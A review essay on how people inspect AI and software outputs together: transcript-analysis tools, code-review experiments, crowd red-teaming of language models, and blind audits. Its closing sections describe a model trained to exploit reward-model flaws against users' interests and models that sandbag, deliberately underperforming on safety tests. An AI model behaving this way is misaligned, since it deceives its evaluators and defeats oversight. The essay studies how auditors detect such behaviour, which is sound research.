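*Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces Docent, a tool from Transluce that uses AI to search transcripts of an AI agent's outputs and actions. According to the post, a transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one example, Docent found that an agent had tried to use software packages that were missing from its test environment. Adding them raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 68.6% to 78% on a benchmark used to assess the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Evaluators would otherwise have underestimated the model. The example shows that Docent can find a consequential fault, but it doesn't measure how much the tool helps a team of reviewers.

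Reviewers can also use Docent to label transcripts together. Transluce's *Analysis Overview* suggests using their labels to guide AI "judges", which then measure how common a behaviour is. This saves a lot of reading, but if the reviewers have persuaded one another to accept a wrong definition, the judges may apply it to every transcript.

Transluce warns on the *Best Practices* page of Docent's documentation that an AI asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when no real one exists. Transluce recommends using AI comparisons to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

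The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs have built a tool that shows an agent's actions, token use and AI-generated labels for its behaviour on one timeline. *Transect* (2026), by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, demonstrates it on a single run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from other agents to which the main agent had delegated work. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses, which a reviewer who read only the finished paper could easily have missed.

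Reviewers can trace each label to the part of the transcript it describes. They sometimes need to do this because Transect labels subordinate agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. For example, the label "checking references" means only that another agent told this one to check them. Transect can also have several AI models label the same behaviour, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement among the models does not prove that they are right.

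### More faults found, fewer verdicts questioned

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) builds on WeAudit and measures the effect of AI help. The researchers asked 71 students to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first. The AI helper could suggest prompts, flag possible failures after a conversation and draft a report.

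| Who wrote the prompt | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Student, without AI help | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Student, during the session with AI help | 17 of 132 (12.9%) |
| AI | 34 of 178 (19.1%) |

With AI help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. As a group, however, the 71 students had already tried every type of strategy and covered every type of failure without help. A team of three would have less variety of its own, so it might gain more from the AI's suggestions. Some students found the suggestions limiting, and six said their later prompts followed the AI's examples.

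The students added little to the AI's judgment of the results. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions, and the students chose the same category of failure in 264 of those 275 (96%). They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Yet only 51 of the 310 exchanges counted as successful attacks. The AI's flags and the count of successful attacks may use different standards, but some students also complained that the AI flagged harmless conversations.

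High agreement would be reassuring if the AI was usually right. Researchers could find out whether students were copying it by hiding its verdict until the students had recorded their own. The dashboard that Park and colleagues built for AI practitioners makes copying hard to notice, because it shows the AI's verdict when it differs from the student's, and a copied verdict doesn't differ. Four practitioners tried the dashboard in separate interviews. They wanted to know what the students had tested, how they had reached each finding, and whether an attack still worked after developers had tried to fix the fault.

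### Warnings about AI summaries

Three position papers from 2026 argue that AI summaries could lead a team to settle on an interpretation too early. They present arguments and designs but do not test teams.

*Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) is about researchers who interpret interviews together. If an AI confidently proposes themes before the researchers have studied the transcripts, they may evaluate its interpretation instead of developing and debating their own. Wang and Kuang want every AI-generated theme to link to the quotations behind it, and they want teams to be able to exclude the AI from stages they choose. They also want the system to raise objections routinely, so that nobody has to risk contradicting a senior colleague.

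Wang and Kuang support their argument with earlier experiments on people who evaluate how easy products are to use. Unprompted AI suggestions led to confirmation bias, while those that came after people had done their own analysis helped them check it. Wang and Kuang predict that the problem will be worse in teams. They also acknowledge that, under their own proposal, an AI that selects which disagreements a team discusses may already be interpreting the data for the team.

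Cheng and Houben base their warning on Goyal and Fussell's detective experiment, which involved no AI. They add that an assertive tone or a diagram may make a weak chain of clues more persuasive. Guan and Rieh worry that colleagues will no longer know how far to trust one another's work. When someone shares a summary, the others may not know whether that person used AI to help with their own analysis or to replace it. The team may then waste time rechecking good work, or accept the summary without discussing it.

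Guan and Rieh propose a workspace in which an AI agent would examine each contribution and suggest where it fits among the team's existing ideas, and people could reject the suggestion. This design might keep rival explanations visible, but it also gives the AI some of the influence that worries Wang and Kuang.

### The missing comparison

None of these evaluations compared people who shared a tool with people who used the same tool separately, on outputs with known errors. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could plant 20 faults in a model's outputs and randomly assign people to groups of three. Some groups would see one another's labels from the start, and others only after each member had recorded a verdict. The rest would be nominal groups, whose members never see one another's labels.

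Every group would have the same time and the same AI help. The researchers would count how many different faults each group found and how many sound outputs it wrongly flagged. They could also run all three arrangements without the AI's verdicts, to see whether those verdicts lead people to miss the same faults. If groups that shared their labels late found as many faults as the people who worked separately and raised fewer false alarms, a shared tool that hid colleagues' verdicts at first would be worth using.

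## Experiments and project records from code review

In the 1990s, software engineers tested whether people catch more errors together or apart. They gave teams documents with known faults, and had some teams meet to discuss them and others only read them separately. The experiment did not use AI, but designers of AI inspection tools have yet to try a similar one. Software companies also keep records of thousands of real reviews, which show what happens when the work matters and the reviewers know the subject.

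### From the meeting to the comment thread

Programmers usually change a large program in small steps, and in code review at least one colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the product. The process described by Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, usually goes like this:

1. The author submits a proposed change through a review tool, which shows the old and new code side by side.
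2. Reviewers read it whenever they have time and attach comments to particular lines.
3. Each comment appears immediately to the author and the other reviewers, who can reply.
4. The author revises the change, and the reviewers vote on it.
5. When the change has enough approvals, somebody merges it into the product.

The older practice, the software inspection, was more formal. Michael Fagan described it at IBM in 1976, and *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) summarises it. Several reviewers each studied the code alone and noted possible faults, then met the author for up to two hours. In the meeting, a "reader" paraphrased the code aloud, the others pointed out faults as they noticed them, and a moderator kept the group from discussing how to fix them. Afterwards the author made the repairs and the moderator checked them.

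A typical new release of AT&T's telephone-switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened the work on one release from 60 weeks to 70, partly because so many people had to find a time to meet. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, puts the effort at 20 person-hours per inspection. That is 30,000 person-hours per release, or about a year's work for 15 people.

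Review tools removed the need to find a common meeting time. An early example was HyperCode, which Lucent Technologies built in the 1990s. Perpich, Perry and colleagues (1997) explain in *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* that an inspector clicked on a line number in a web browser and typed a comment, which all the participants could read. Porter and Votta (1997) report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that early results suggested HyperCode shortened inspections by about 25% with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Developers liked it so much that they adopted it before the researchers could run their planned controlled experiments.

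The new process omits both the meeting and the private reading that came before it. Fagan's inspectors formed their own opinions before they heard anyone else's, but today the second reviewer to open a code change may find the first reviewer's comments already there. Researchers have tested the effects of the two omissions separately.

### What meetings contributed

In a survey at AT&T, 79% of developers named "synergy" as a reason inspections worked, meaning that reviewers who meet find faults they would miss alone. In 1993 Lawrence Votta checked this by counting how many of the faults recorded in 13 design inspections were first found at the meeting. About 5% were, and reviewers had found the rest before they met.

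Votta suggested that the author and moderator should instead see each reviewer separately. He estimated the working time this would take as

3*ka* + 3*t*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of reviewers, *a* is the ten minutes for starting and ending each conversation, *t* is the two hours of a normal meeting, and each *p* is the share of the faults that one reviewer found. The 3 is the number of people in each conversation. With four reviewers who each found 30% of the faults, the conversations would take 2 + 7.2 = 9.2 hours of working time. A two-hour meeting of the same four reviewers with the author, a moderator and a recorder would take 14 hours of working time.

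A later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company seemed to contradict Votta. On average, inspectors first found 33% of the faults at the meeting. They found no new faults at many meetings, but as many as 80% of the faults at some.

In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995) found that high meeting gains went with particular developers, whichever team they were on. Some developers looked for faults while reading alone, but others read only to become familiar with the code and left the search for the meeting, so their "gains" were partly postponed work. In the 40% of inspections with usable notes, only 30% of the gains came during or just after a visible group discussion. Many of the rest may simply have come from looking at the code a second time.

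To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look, McCarthy and colleagues put 21 graduate students into teams of three and gave them two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Every team had two sessions of the same length. Some teams met in the second session. In the others, called nominal groups, each member kept searching alone and the researchers pooled the findings.

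| First session, then second session | Water level | Cruise control | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read to become familiar, then meet to find faults | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) | 27% |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) | 26% |
| Search alone, then search alone again | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) | 45% |

McCarthy and colleagues report overall rates of 19%, 23% and 46%. These figures slightly overstate the difference, because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, in which teams found a larger share of the faults. When the two documents are weighted equally, as in the last column of the table, the teams that never met still found a much larger share of the faults, but some cells contain a single team, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

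Porter and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers, and the teams without meetings again found the most faults. In both runs, people who searched alone did about equally well in the first session whether or not a meeting followed. The difference arose in the second session, when people found more new faults by reading for another hour or two than by holding a discussion. The researchers also checked whether meetings were better at revealing particular faults. Teams that met found five of the 42 water-level faults more often than teams that did not, but only one of those differences was statistically significant, and a result like that can be expected by chance across 42 separate tests.

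Johnson and Tjahjono reached a milder conclusion in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), an experiment with 24 groups of three. Groups that met did not find significantly more defects than groups that didn't, and their reviews took significantly more effort. But the groups that met reported significantly fewer false alarms, and participants preferred the meetings. Porter and Johnson re-analysed both experiments within one framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) and found "many striking similarities" between the results.

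The professionals who worked without meetings also raised the most false alarms. A false alarm in code review is like under-reliance on an AI, because the reviewer rejects something that was right. When nobody discusses the findings, one person's misreading stays on the list, and the code's author has to investigate it. At a meeting, a colleague can quickly explain why the code is correct. But the team can also drop real faults from the list during the discussion. In another experiment, with 16 student teams, the number of faults first noticed at the meeting was about the same as the number that a member had found alone but the team never recorded. Porter and colleagues list several possible reasons for such losses, including pressure to follow the majority, one person who dominates, and fear of sounding stupid.

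The experiments therefore support holding meetings to sort findings but not to search for them. Philip Johnson built review software on this pattern in the 1990s. Reviewers first worked without seeing one another's comments. Then all the comments became public, and the reviewers added to them and voted on each. In *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*, Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl tested software for the sorting stage with 37 people. The software reduced effort and helped teams identify false alarms while losing fewer real defects.

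The three dam reviewers could likewise read the flood chapter separately, reread it separately on another day, and then meet only to decide which of their objections were sound. The results may not fully apply to them, though, because members of the inspection teams all had the same document and similar training. A meeting is more useful when the hydrologist and the engineer know different facts, as in a hidden profile.

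### Comments that everybody can see

Spadini and colleagues tested the other change, making comments visible. They expected that a reviewer who read a comment about one kind of bug would look for more bugs of that kind and overlook others. If so, code review would have a serious flaw, and projects would do better to hide comments until everyone had finished, as many scientific journals do with referees' reports.

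The 85 participants, most of them professional programmers, each reviewed one of two short pieces of Java code online. Each piece contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Half the participants saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The others saw no comments. The experimenters counted how many participants found the other similar bug and how many found the bug of a different kind.

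In one piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for "null", the value that stands for no data. The program crashes if it receives null where it expects a number. Reviewers seldom look for this mistake because they assume another part of the program has already checked. In the other piece, the comment was about a mistake reviewers normally look for, a "corner case", in which an unusual input makes the program return a wrong answer.

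| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment about a missing null check** | | |
| Found the second bug of that kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Found the bug of the other kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| **Comment about a corner case** | | |
| Found the second bug of that kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Found the bug of the other kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

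Only the large difference in the first row was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment reminds reviewers of things they tend to forget and does not distract them from the rest. They see no reason to hide comments, since doing so would also make reviewers report the same bugs twice and learn less from one another.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. In the code with the null bugs, people who saw the comment found an average of 1.3 of the two remaining bugs, while those who didn't see it found 0.9. A reviewer who points out a wrong unit in one table of the dam analysis might similarly prompt colleagues to check the units in every other table.

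The evidence that comments do not distract is weaker. People who saw a comment found the other kind of bug less often in both pieces of code, and overall 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. With 85 participants, the true effect could be anything from a loss of more than 25 percentage points to a gain of about ten. Spadini and colleagues argue that the effect would be trivial even if a larger experiment confirmed it, but the difference in the first piece of code was 15 points, which would matter to a team looking for one serious bug.

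An older experiment gives some independent support to their view. Porter and Votta compared 23 teams of three that inspected specifications. Some reviewers searched however they liked, some used a general checklist, and some followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, with a different class for each member. Reviewers who followed a procedure found more of the faults it targeted and no fewer of the others. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those who searched however they liked. Directing reviewers' attention can evidently help a team, at least when each member looks for something different.

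Every comment in Spadini's experiment was also correct. No participant saw a colleague wrongly report a bug or write "looks fine" beside faulty code, so the experiment does not cover the engineer's remark that silenced the hydrologist. Spadini and colleagues cite some observational evidence on that point. Thongtanunam and Hassan examined tens of thousands of changes to two open-source programs, where later reviewers can see earlier votes. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as those before them was linked to how likely a change was to contain defects, although other factors had stronger links. This fits with visible votes influencing later reviewers, but reviewers may also agree because they see the same code.

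### Two reviewers or four

Researchers tested whether extra reviewers find new faults by following a real project at Lucent for 18 months. The project was building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The researchers assigned 88 inspections at random to one, two or four reviewers, and to one team or two. According to Porter and Votta, inspections with one reviewer were less effective than those with two, but two reviewers did no worse than four.

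The arrangement of reviewers explained about 3% of the variation in the number of faults found. The size and purpose of the code, together with who reviewed it, explained about 50%. The experiment had only 88 inspections across seven arrangements, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a third or fourth reviewer. Still, a manager has good reason to prefer one reviewer who knows the code well over two additional reviewers.

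Training may also matter more than the number of reviewers. Porter and colleagues describe a company that had taught its developers how to run inspections but not how to read code. One of three development groups then received a day and a half of training in reading programs. Its customers reported 90% fewer defects afterward, while the other two groups saw no change. The group was not chosen at random, so something else may have contributed.

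Adding reviewers helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because people tend to miss the same things. In one experiment, nine teams of three students searched a requirements document for 99 planted defects. The average team found 35%, and all nine together found 78%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 98%:

1 − 0.65⁹ ≈ 0.98

The 27 students spent 324 hours on the inspection, and together they missed more than a fifth of the defects. The nine teams combined found more than twice as many defects as a single team, and no defect was found by all nine.

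Modern projects have settled on small numbers of reviewers without such experiments. In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared review at Microsoft, in projects led by Google and elsewhere, and concluded that two reviewers were usually about right. A 2018 study found that fewer than a quarter of changes at Google had more than one reviewer. Spadini and colleagues cite research on three open-source projects in which three to five people took part in each review. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (2014), Rigby and colleagues find it surprising that most large, successful open-source projects adopted peer review at all, when companies with tight schedules had struggled to keep inspections going.

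These figures describe what projects do, and projects use review for more than finding defects. Developers at Google and Microsoft also use it to teach junior colleagues and to make sure that more than one person understands each part of the program. In the inspections that Porter and colleagues examined, about 60% of the recorded issues had no effect on how the program behaved. A second reviewer may therefore be worthwhile even if they find no additional bugs.

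Project records are also weak evidence of causation. The largest set, from Lucent, covers almost 3,000 inspections. Reviewers reported their findings at a meeting in some inspections and sent them in from their desks in others. For new code, Perpich and colleagues report 0.029 faults found per line with a meeting and 0.030 without, which agrees well with the experiments. For repairs to existing code, the figures were 0.0037 with a meeting and 0.0031 without. Perpich and colleagues treat that difference as practically zero, although it is statistically significant and the rate was almost a fifth higher with a meeting.

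The fault counts are not good evidence that meetings helped with repairs. Repairs that went to a meeting averaged 59 lines, compared with 26 for the others, presumably because people held meetings for the difficult ones. Difficult repairs probably contain more faults per line, so reviewers would find more in them even if the meeting added nothing. The counts are also ambiguous, since a high count may mean either careful reviewers or bad code.

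The same problem affects any comparison between changes with two reviewers and changes with four. If a project sends its riskiest changes to more people, its records may show more later defects in changes with many reviewers, even though every reviewer helped. Researchers can adjust for the length of a change or the experience of its author, but not for a manager's unrecorded feeling that a change is risky. Random assignment, as in the compiler project, avoids this problem.

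### When an AI writes the first review

AI can now write the first review comment that everyone else sees. In 2024 OpenAI trained a language model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is much the same effect as an inspection meeting has. The model is long out of date, but the practice of reviewing code with AI has spread, and researchers have since studied what professional developers do when an AI has reviewed the code first.

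*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment, with more than 50 hours of recorded work, in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those given the AI review judged most of the issues it raised to be valid. They concentrated on the places it pointed to and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor issues than developers who worked without the AI, but not more serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

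This seems to conflict with Spadini's result, in which a colleague's comment did not measurably reduce the search for other bugs. One likely reason for the difference is that Spadini's participants saw only one comment on one line, so the rest of the code was plainly unexamined. An AI review covers the whole program, so a reader can take the lack of a comment on a passage as a sign that the passage is sound. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot may have made the same assumption. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their code, their participants and what they measured.

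The loss could be larger for a team than for one person. The 29 developers worked individually, but colleagues who all start from the same AI review will probably miss the same bugs. A team could have one member review the change without seeing the AI's comments. This would take no extra time, since using the AI review didn't save any of the developers time.

Another option is for the AI to help only when asked. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment in which developers tried two versions of an AI assistant in their usual working environment. One summarised the change and highlighted possible concerns before the developer started reading, while the other responded only when the developer asked it something. The second version was meant to let reviewers examine all the code without "unconsciously depending on the AI's initial hints". The experiment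 examined developers' experience of the two versions, so it can't show which one leads them to catch more bugs.

False alarms also remain a problem. For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experienced developers judged AI-written reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. They complained that some comments were irrelevant or completely wrong, for instance about a variable's type, and that others were too wordy. The AI was instructed to be critical and to mention only things to improve, so it had little room to answer that the code was fine. Because the survey covered the developers' opinions of the AI's comments, it was better suited to revealing false alarms than bugs the AI didn't mention.

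### When an AI writes the code

Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. As AI takes over writing code, people's contribution to its quality depends more on how well they review it.

Reading speed limits how much reviewers can do. In an IBM study that Porter and colleagues describe, teams inspected the same piece of code 106 times. Those that covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more defects, while teams of three, four and five did equally well. At 125 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 16 hours to read a 2,000-line change, which an AI agent can write in far less time. A company that adds reviewers but asks each to read faster may therefore gain little.

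Reviewers might compensate by being more suspicious of code that they know came from an AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of people who reviewed short pieces of code containing planted faults. Some participants saw a note attributing certain passages to "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, while others saw the same passages without the note. Reviewers took more time when the label was present but did not scrutinize the code more closely. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that people approve AI code with little checking, but it also suggests that labelling such code is not enough to change how people examine it.

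Because the code was the same with and without the label, the experiment isolates the effect of reviewers' beliefs about its origin. It does not cover ways real AI code may differ from human code. The participants also worked on extracts they could finish in ten minutes and had no tests to run. A developer with a queue of long changes at the end of the day may not spend as much time on them.

Project records could supply the missing realism, but they have the same problem as the Lucent data. Suppose a company finds that its reviewers approve AI-written changes faster and with less discussion. The reviewers may be careless, or the changes may be routine ones that developers were happy to hand over to an agent. A low rate of later defects would be equally hard to interpret. To find out whether a second human reviewer helps, the company could use random assignment, as Lucent's researchers did,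 to decide which AI-written changes get one, and then track both sets after release.

AI authorship may also change what discussion can achieve. In an inspection meeting or a comment thread, a human author can explain why a strange-looking line is there, which is one way to resolve a false alarm. When an agent has written the change, the developer who submits it may know little more about it than the reviewers do. They can ask the agent for its reasons, but somebody has to check its answer too.

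## Red-teaming exercises and blind audits by teams

People who red-team an AI model deliberately try to make it fail. Code reviewers usually know what a program is meant to do, but red-teamers have no specification for most of what a model might write, so they have to search widely and then decide whether what they found is a fault.

Organisations that red-team or audit a model may have many individuals test it in parallel, hold a public contest, give the job to one expert team, or have separate teams work on the same model. None of the exercises described here compared two of these arrangements under the same conditions, so most of the evidence on whether testers do better together or apart is indirect.

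### Crowds of individuals

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe an early large exercise run by Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who held separate conversations with AI assistants and tried to make them produce something harmful. The workers made 38,961 attempts, on models that are long obsolete.

Only about 50 workers made some 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by repeatedly sending the same request with a word or two changed. A large number of attempts may therefore contain few different ideas.

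The crowd also left gaps. Nobody tried to obtain harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, found successful types of attack that the crowd had missed. This shows that hundreds of people who never speak to one another can all overlook the same attacks, though it doesn't prove that a small team beats a crowd, since the staff knew the models better.

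In August 2023, the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas held a public red-teaming event, the first of its kind according to Mislove (2023), a White House official at the time. According to the organisers' report, quoted by OODA Loop, 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models on 21 topics in two and a half days. Contestants had 50 minutes each and competed for a graphics card (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*).

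If every contestant used one full session, together they spent about 1,900 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. But no contestant could follow a suspicion for a whole afternoon, and people competing for a prize have little reason to share a promising lead. The organisers of a later contest wanted to find major flaws in a model instead of single failures, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Establishing such a flaw requires showing a pattern, which takes longer than producing one bad answer.

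### Where people looked

One way to reduce duplication is to tell people where to search. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google with 225 red-teamers, who produced 8,360 conversations. Software wrote separate instructions for each attempt by combining up to five settings, including the rule to make the model break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves.

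Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples from their own exercise, Anthropic's and DEF CON's with conversations in which ordinary users had flagged an AI system's behaviour as undesirable. They sorted all the conversations into 20 themes. The table shows the three most common themes in each sample and their share of the conversations.

| Source | Three commonest themes | Share |
|---|---|---|
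| Anthropic's crowd | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and account security | 43% |
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
| Conversations flagged by users | Advice and recommendations; images and software; refusals and AI training | 55% |

The three red-teaming exercises share none of their most common themes. STAR's conversations were about as concentrated as those of Anthropic's crowd, but on the areas STAR's designers had assigned. Assigning areas therefore let the organisers control where people looked but did not broaden the search overall.

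All three exercises largely missed users' most common complaint. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red-teamers' conversations. This is partly because red-teamers were looking for harmful content, while users also flag answers that are merely bad. The conversations also came from different AI systems, and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting. The gap still matters for people who check an AI's analysis, because a misread river flow is more like bad advice than hate speech. Dividing up a list of dangers in advance helps a team cover everything on the list, but it leaves nobody to search for problems outside it.

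### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Red-teamers' finds are useful only if somebody can tell which of them are real. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate how far the attacker had succeeded. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

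A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the attacker's own rating counted as a fourth opinion, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was also excluded.

To see what 0.49 means in practice, suppose that two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, which is about the share that attackers claimed. By chance, they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or about 54.5%, of the cases. With a kappa of 0.49 they agree on

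0.545 + 0.49 × 0.455 ≈ 77%

so they still disagree on nearly one attack in four. The reviewers could also discuss their work and share examples in a common Slack channel. Some of their agreement may therefore come from conventions they had worked out together, and reviewers with no contact might have agreed less.

In STAR, two annotators separately rated whether the model had broken the assigned rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and gave their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbiter read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when they reduced it to yes or no. These figures don't measure how well arbitration worked, because it was meant to settle disagreements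 after they arose.

Arbiters typically weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. They often identified the point in dispute, such as whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype counts as promoting it. Once a team has settled such a question, it can apply the answer to later cases.

If one annotator answers "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", nobody arbitrates, because these opposite verdicts are only one step apart. Nobody arbitrates when both annotators make the same mistake, either. STAR's arbiters also saw the earlier opinions, unlike the tiebreakers in Berger's decision tree. Reading the annotators' reasons may have helped the arbiters or anchored them, but we can't tell which because the exercise had no correct answers to compare against.

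Ratings also depend on who gives them. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Insiders may recognise an indirect reference that outsiders miss, as some of WeAudit's reporters may have done, but they are not automatically right. Group membership made no significant difference to how well people attacked the model.

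Software judges can also disagree about whether an output is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and compares eight ways of judging harmfulness on identical AI outputs. The attack success rate changed with the choice of judge and with the score above which an output counted as harmful. In one comparison, these choices changed which of two models looked safer. If two teams report different success rates for the same model, the cause may therefore be their judges rather than their skill. The review's own classification of papers has a related weakness. One author classified each paper before the group checked it together, so agreement between independent judgments can't be calculated.

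### Pay, distress and company

Red-teamers and reviewers spend hours with unpleasant material. Based on interviews with professional content moderators, Ganguli and colleagues set up a Slack channel for reviewers so that they could support each other. Reviewers could also preview a harmful passage and skip it. In a well-being survey they reported mostly positive feelings, but the survey was optional, and people who were upset may have ignored it.

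Contact with colleagues through the channel may protect reviewers from distress, but it also makes their ratings less independent. An organisation could have both support and independent ratings by letting reviewers talk freely about everything except conversations that someone still has to rate.

STAR's organisers paid people by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush. Hourly pay also removes the incentive to send the same request with one word changed. The organisers gave people rest breaks and the right to opt out. Neither exercise tested whether pay or support affected the number of faults people found.

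### Four teams, one planted objective

Blind audits avoid arguments about what counts as a finding because the organisers know what they planted in the model. In the best-known blind audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave one model to four separate teams at Anthropic (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Developers often train an AI model with a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

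The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it. They had three days to find out whether the model behaved in worrying ways, and why. Three teams could examine its internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

The three teams with full access found the objective in the time allowed, and the fourth did not. The successful teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret.

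Restricted access is a plausible explanation for the fourth team's failure, since the training data contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. But the teams also differed in their members and methods. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The fourth team also lacked access to both the model's internal workings and the training data, so its failure can't show which mattered more.

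An organisation has reason to use separate teams because any one of them may fail. If Anthropic had relied on the fourth team alone, it would have missed the objective. Separation also kept one team's dead end from misleading the others, as in Zollman's model of researchers who don't see all of one another's results. The three successful teams reached the same answer without talking to each other, although they all relied on the same training data.

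The exercise can't show that teams do better than individuals, because nobody worked alone. The crowd exercises can't show this either, because almost all their participants did. Comparing the two kinds of exercise would be meaningless because the participants differed so much in skill, access and time.

### A confident team and five models

Every team in that audit had a model with a real fault, so a team that simply assumed a fault would have been right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that mixed faulty models with sound ones. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a safety test. At the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, a "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were sound, but the red team had given some of the models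 odd habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion.

A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, the team could read the models' answers, question the models, and use probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. For another 80 person-hours, it could also train the models on examples of correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. The team received no feedback on its performance between the two stages. To win outright, it had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every other model no more than 50%.

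| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If it had declared every model sound, it would have been right about three. In its first report, it wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team's stated probabilities were probably more extreme than its actual beliefs.

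This looks like premature convergence, but the paper records the team's verdicts and methods, not its discussions, so readers cannot tell whether anyone had doubts about Cedar and kept quiet. The team did have contrary evidence. Its probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms and were hard to interpret, so the team gave them little weight. It relied mainly on reading and questioning, which the red team had prepared for.

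In the second phase, the team reversed its verdict on Cedar after training on a single correct example sharply raised Cedar's scores. So at least on Cedar, the team was willing to give up its first answer when the evidence was clear. It ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or Oak on the one test where it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests that these checks would probably have corrected both verdicts. Lack of time therefore explains part of the second failure as well as any group process could.

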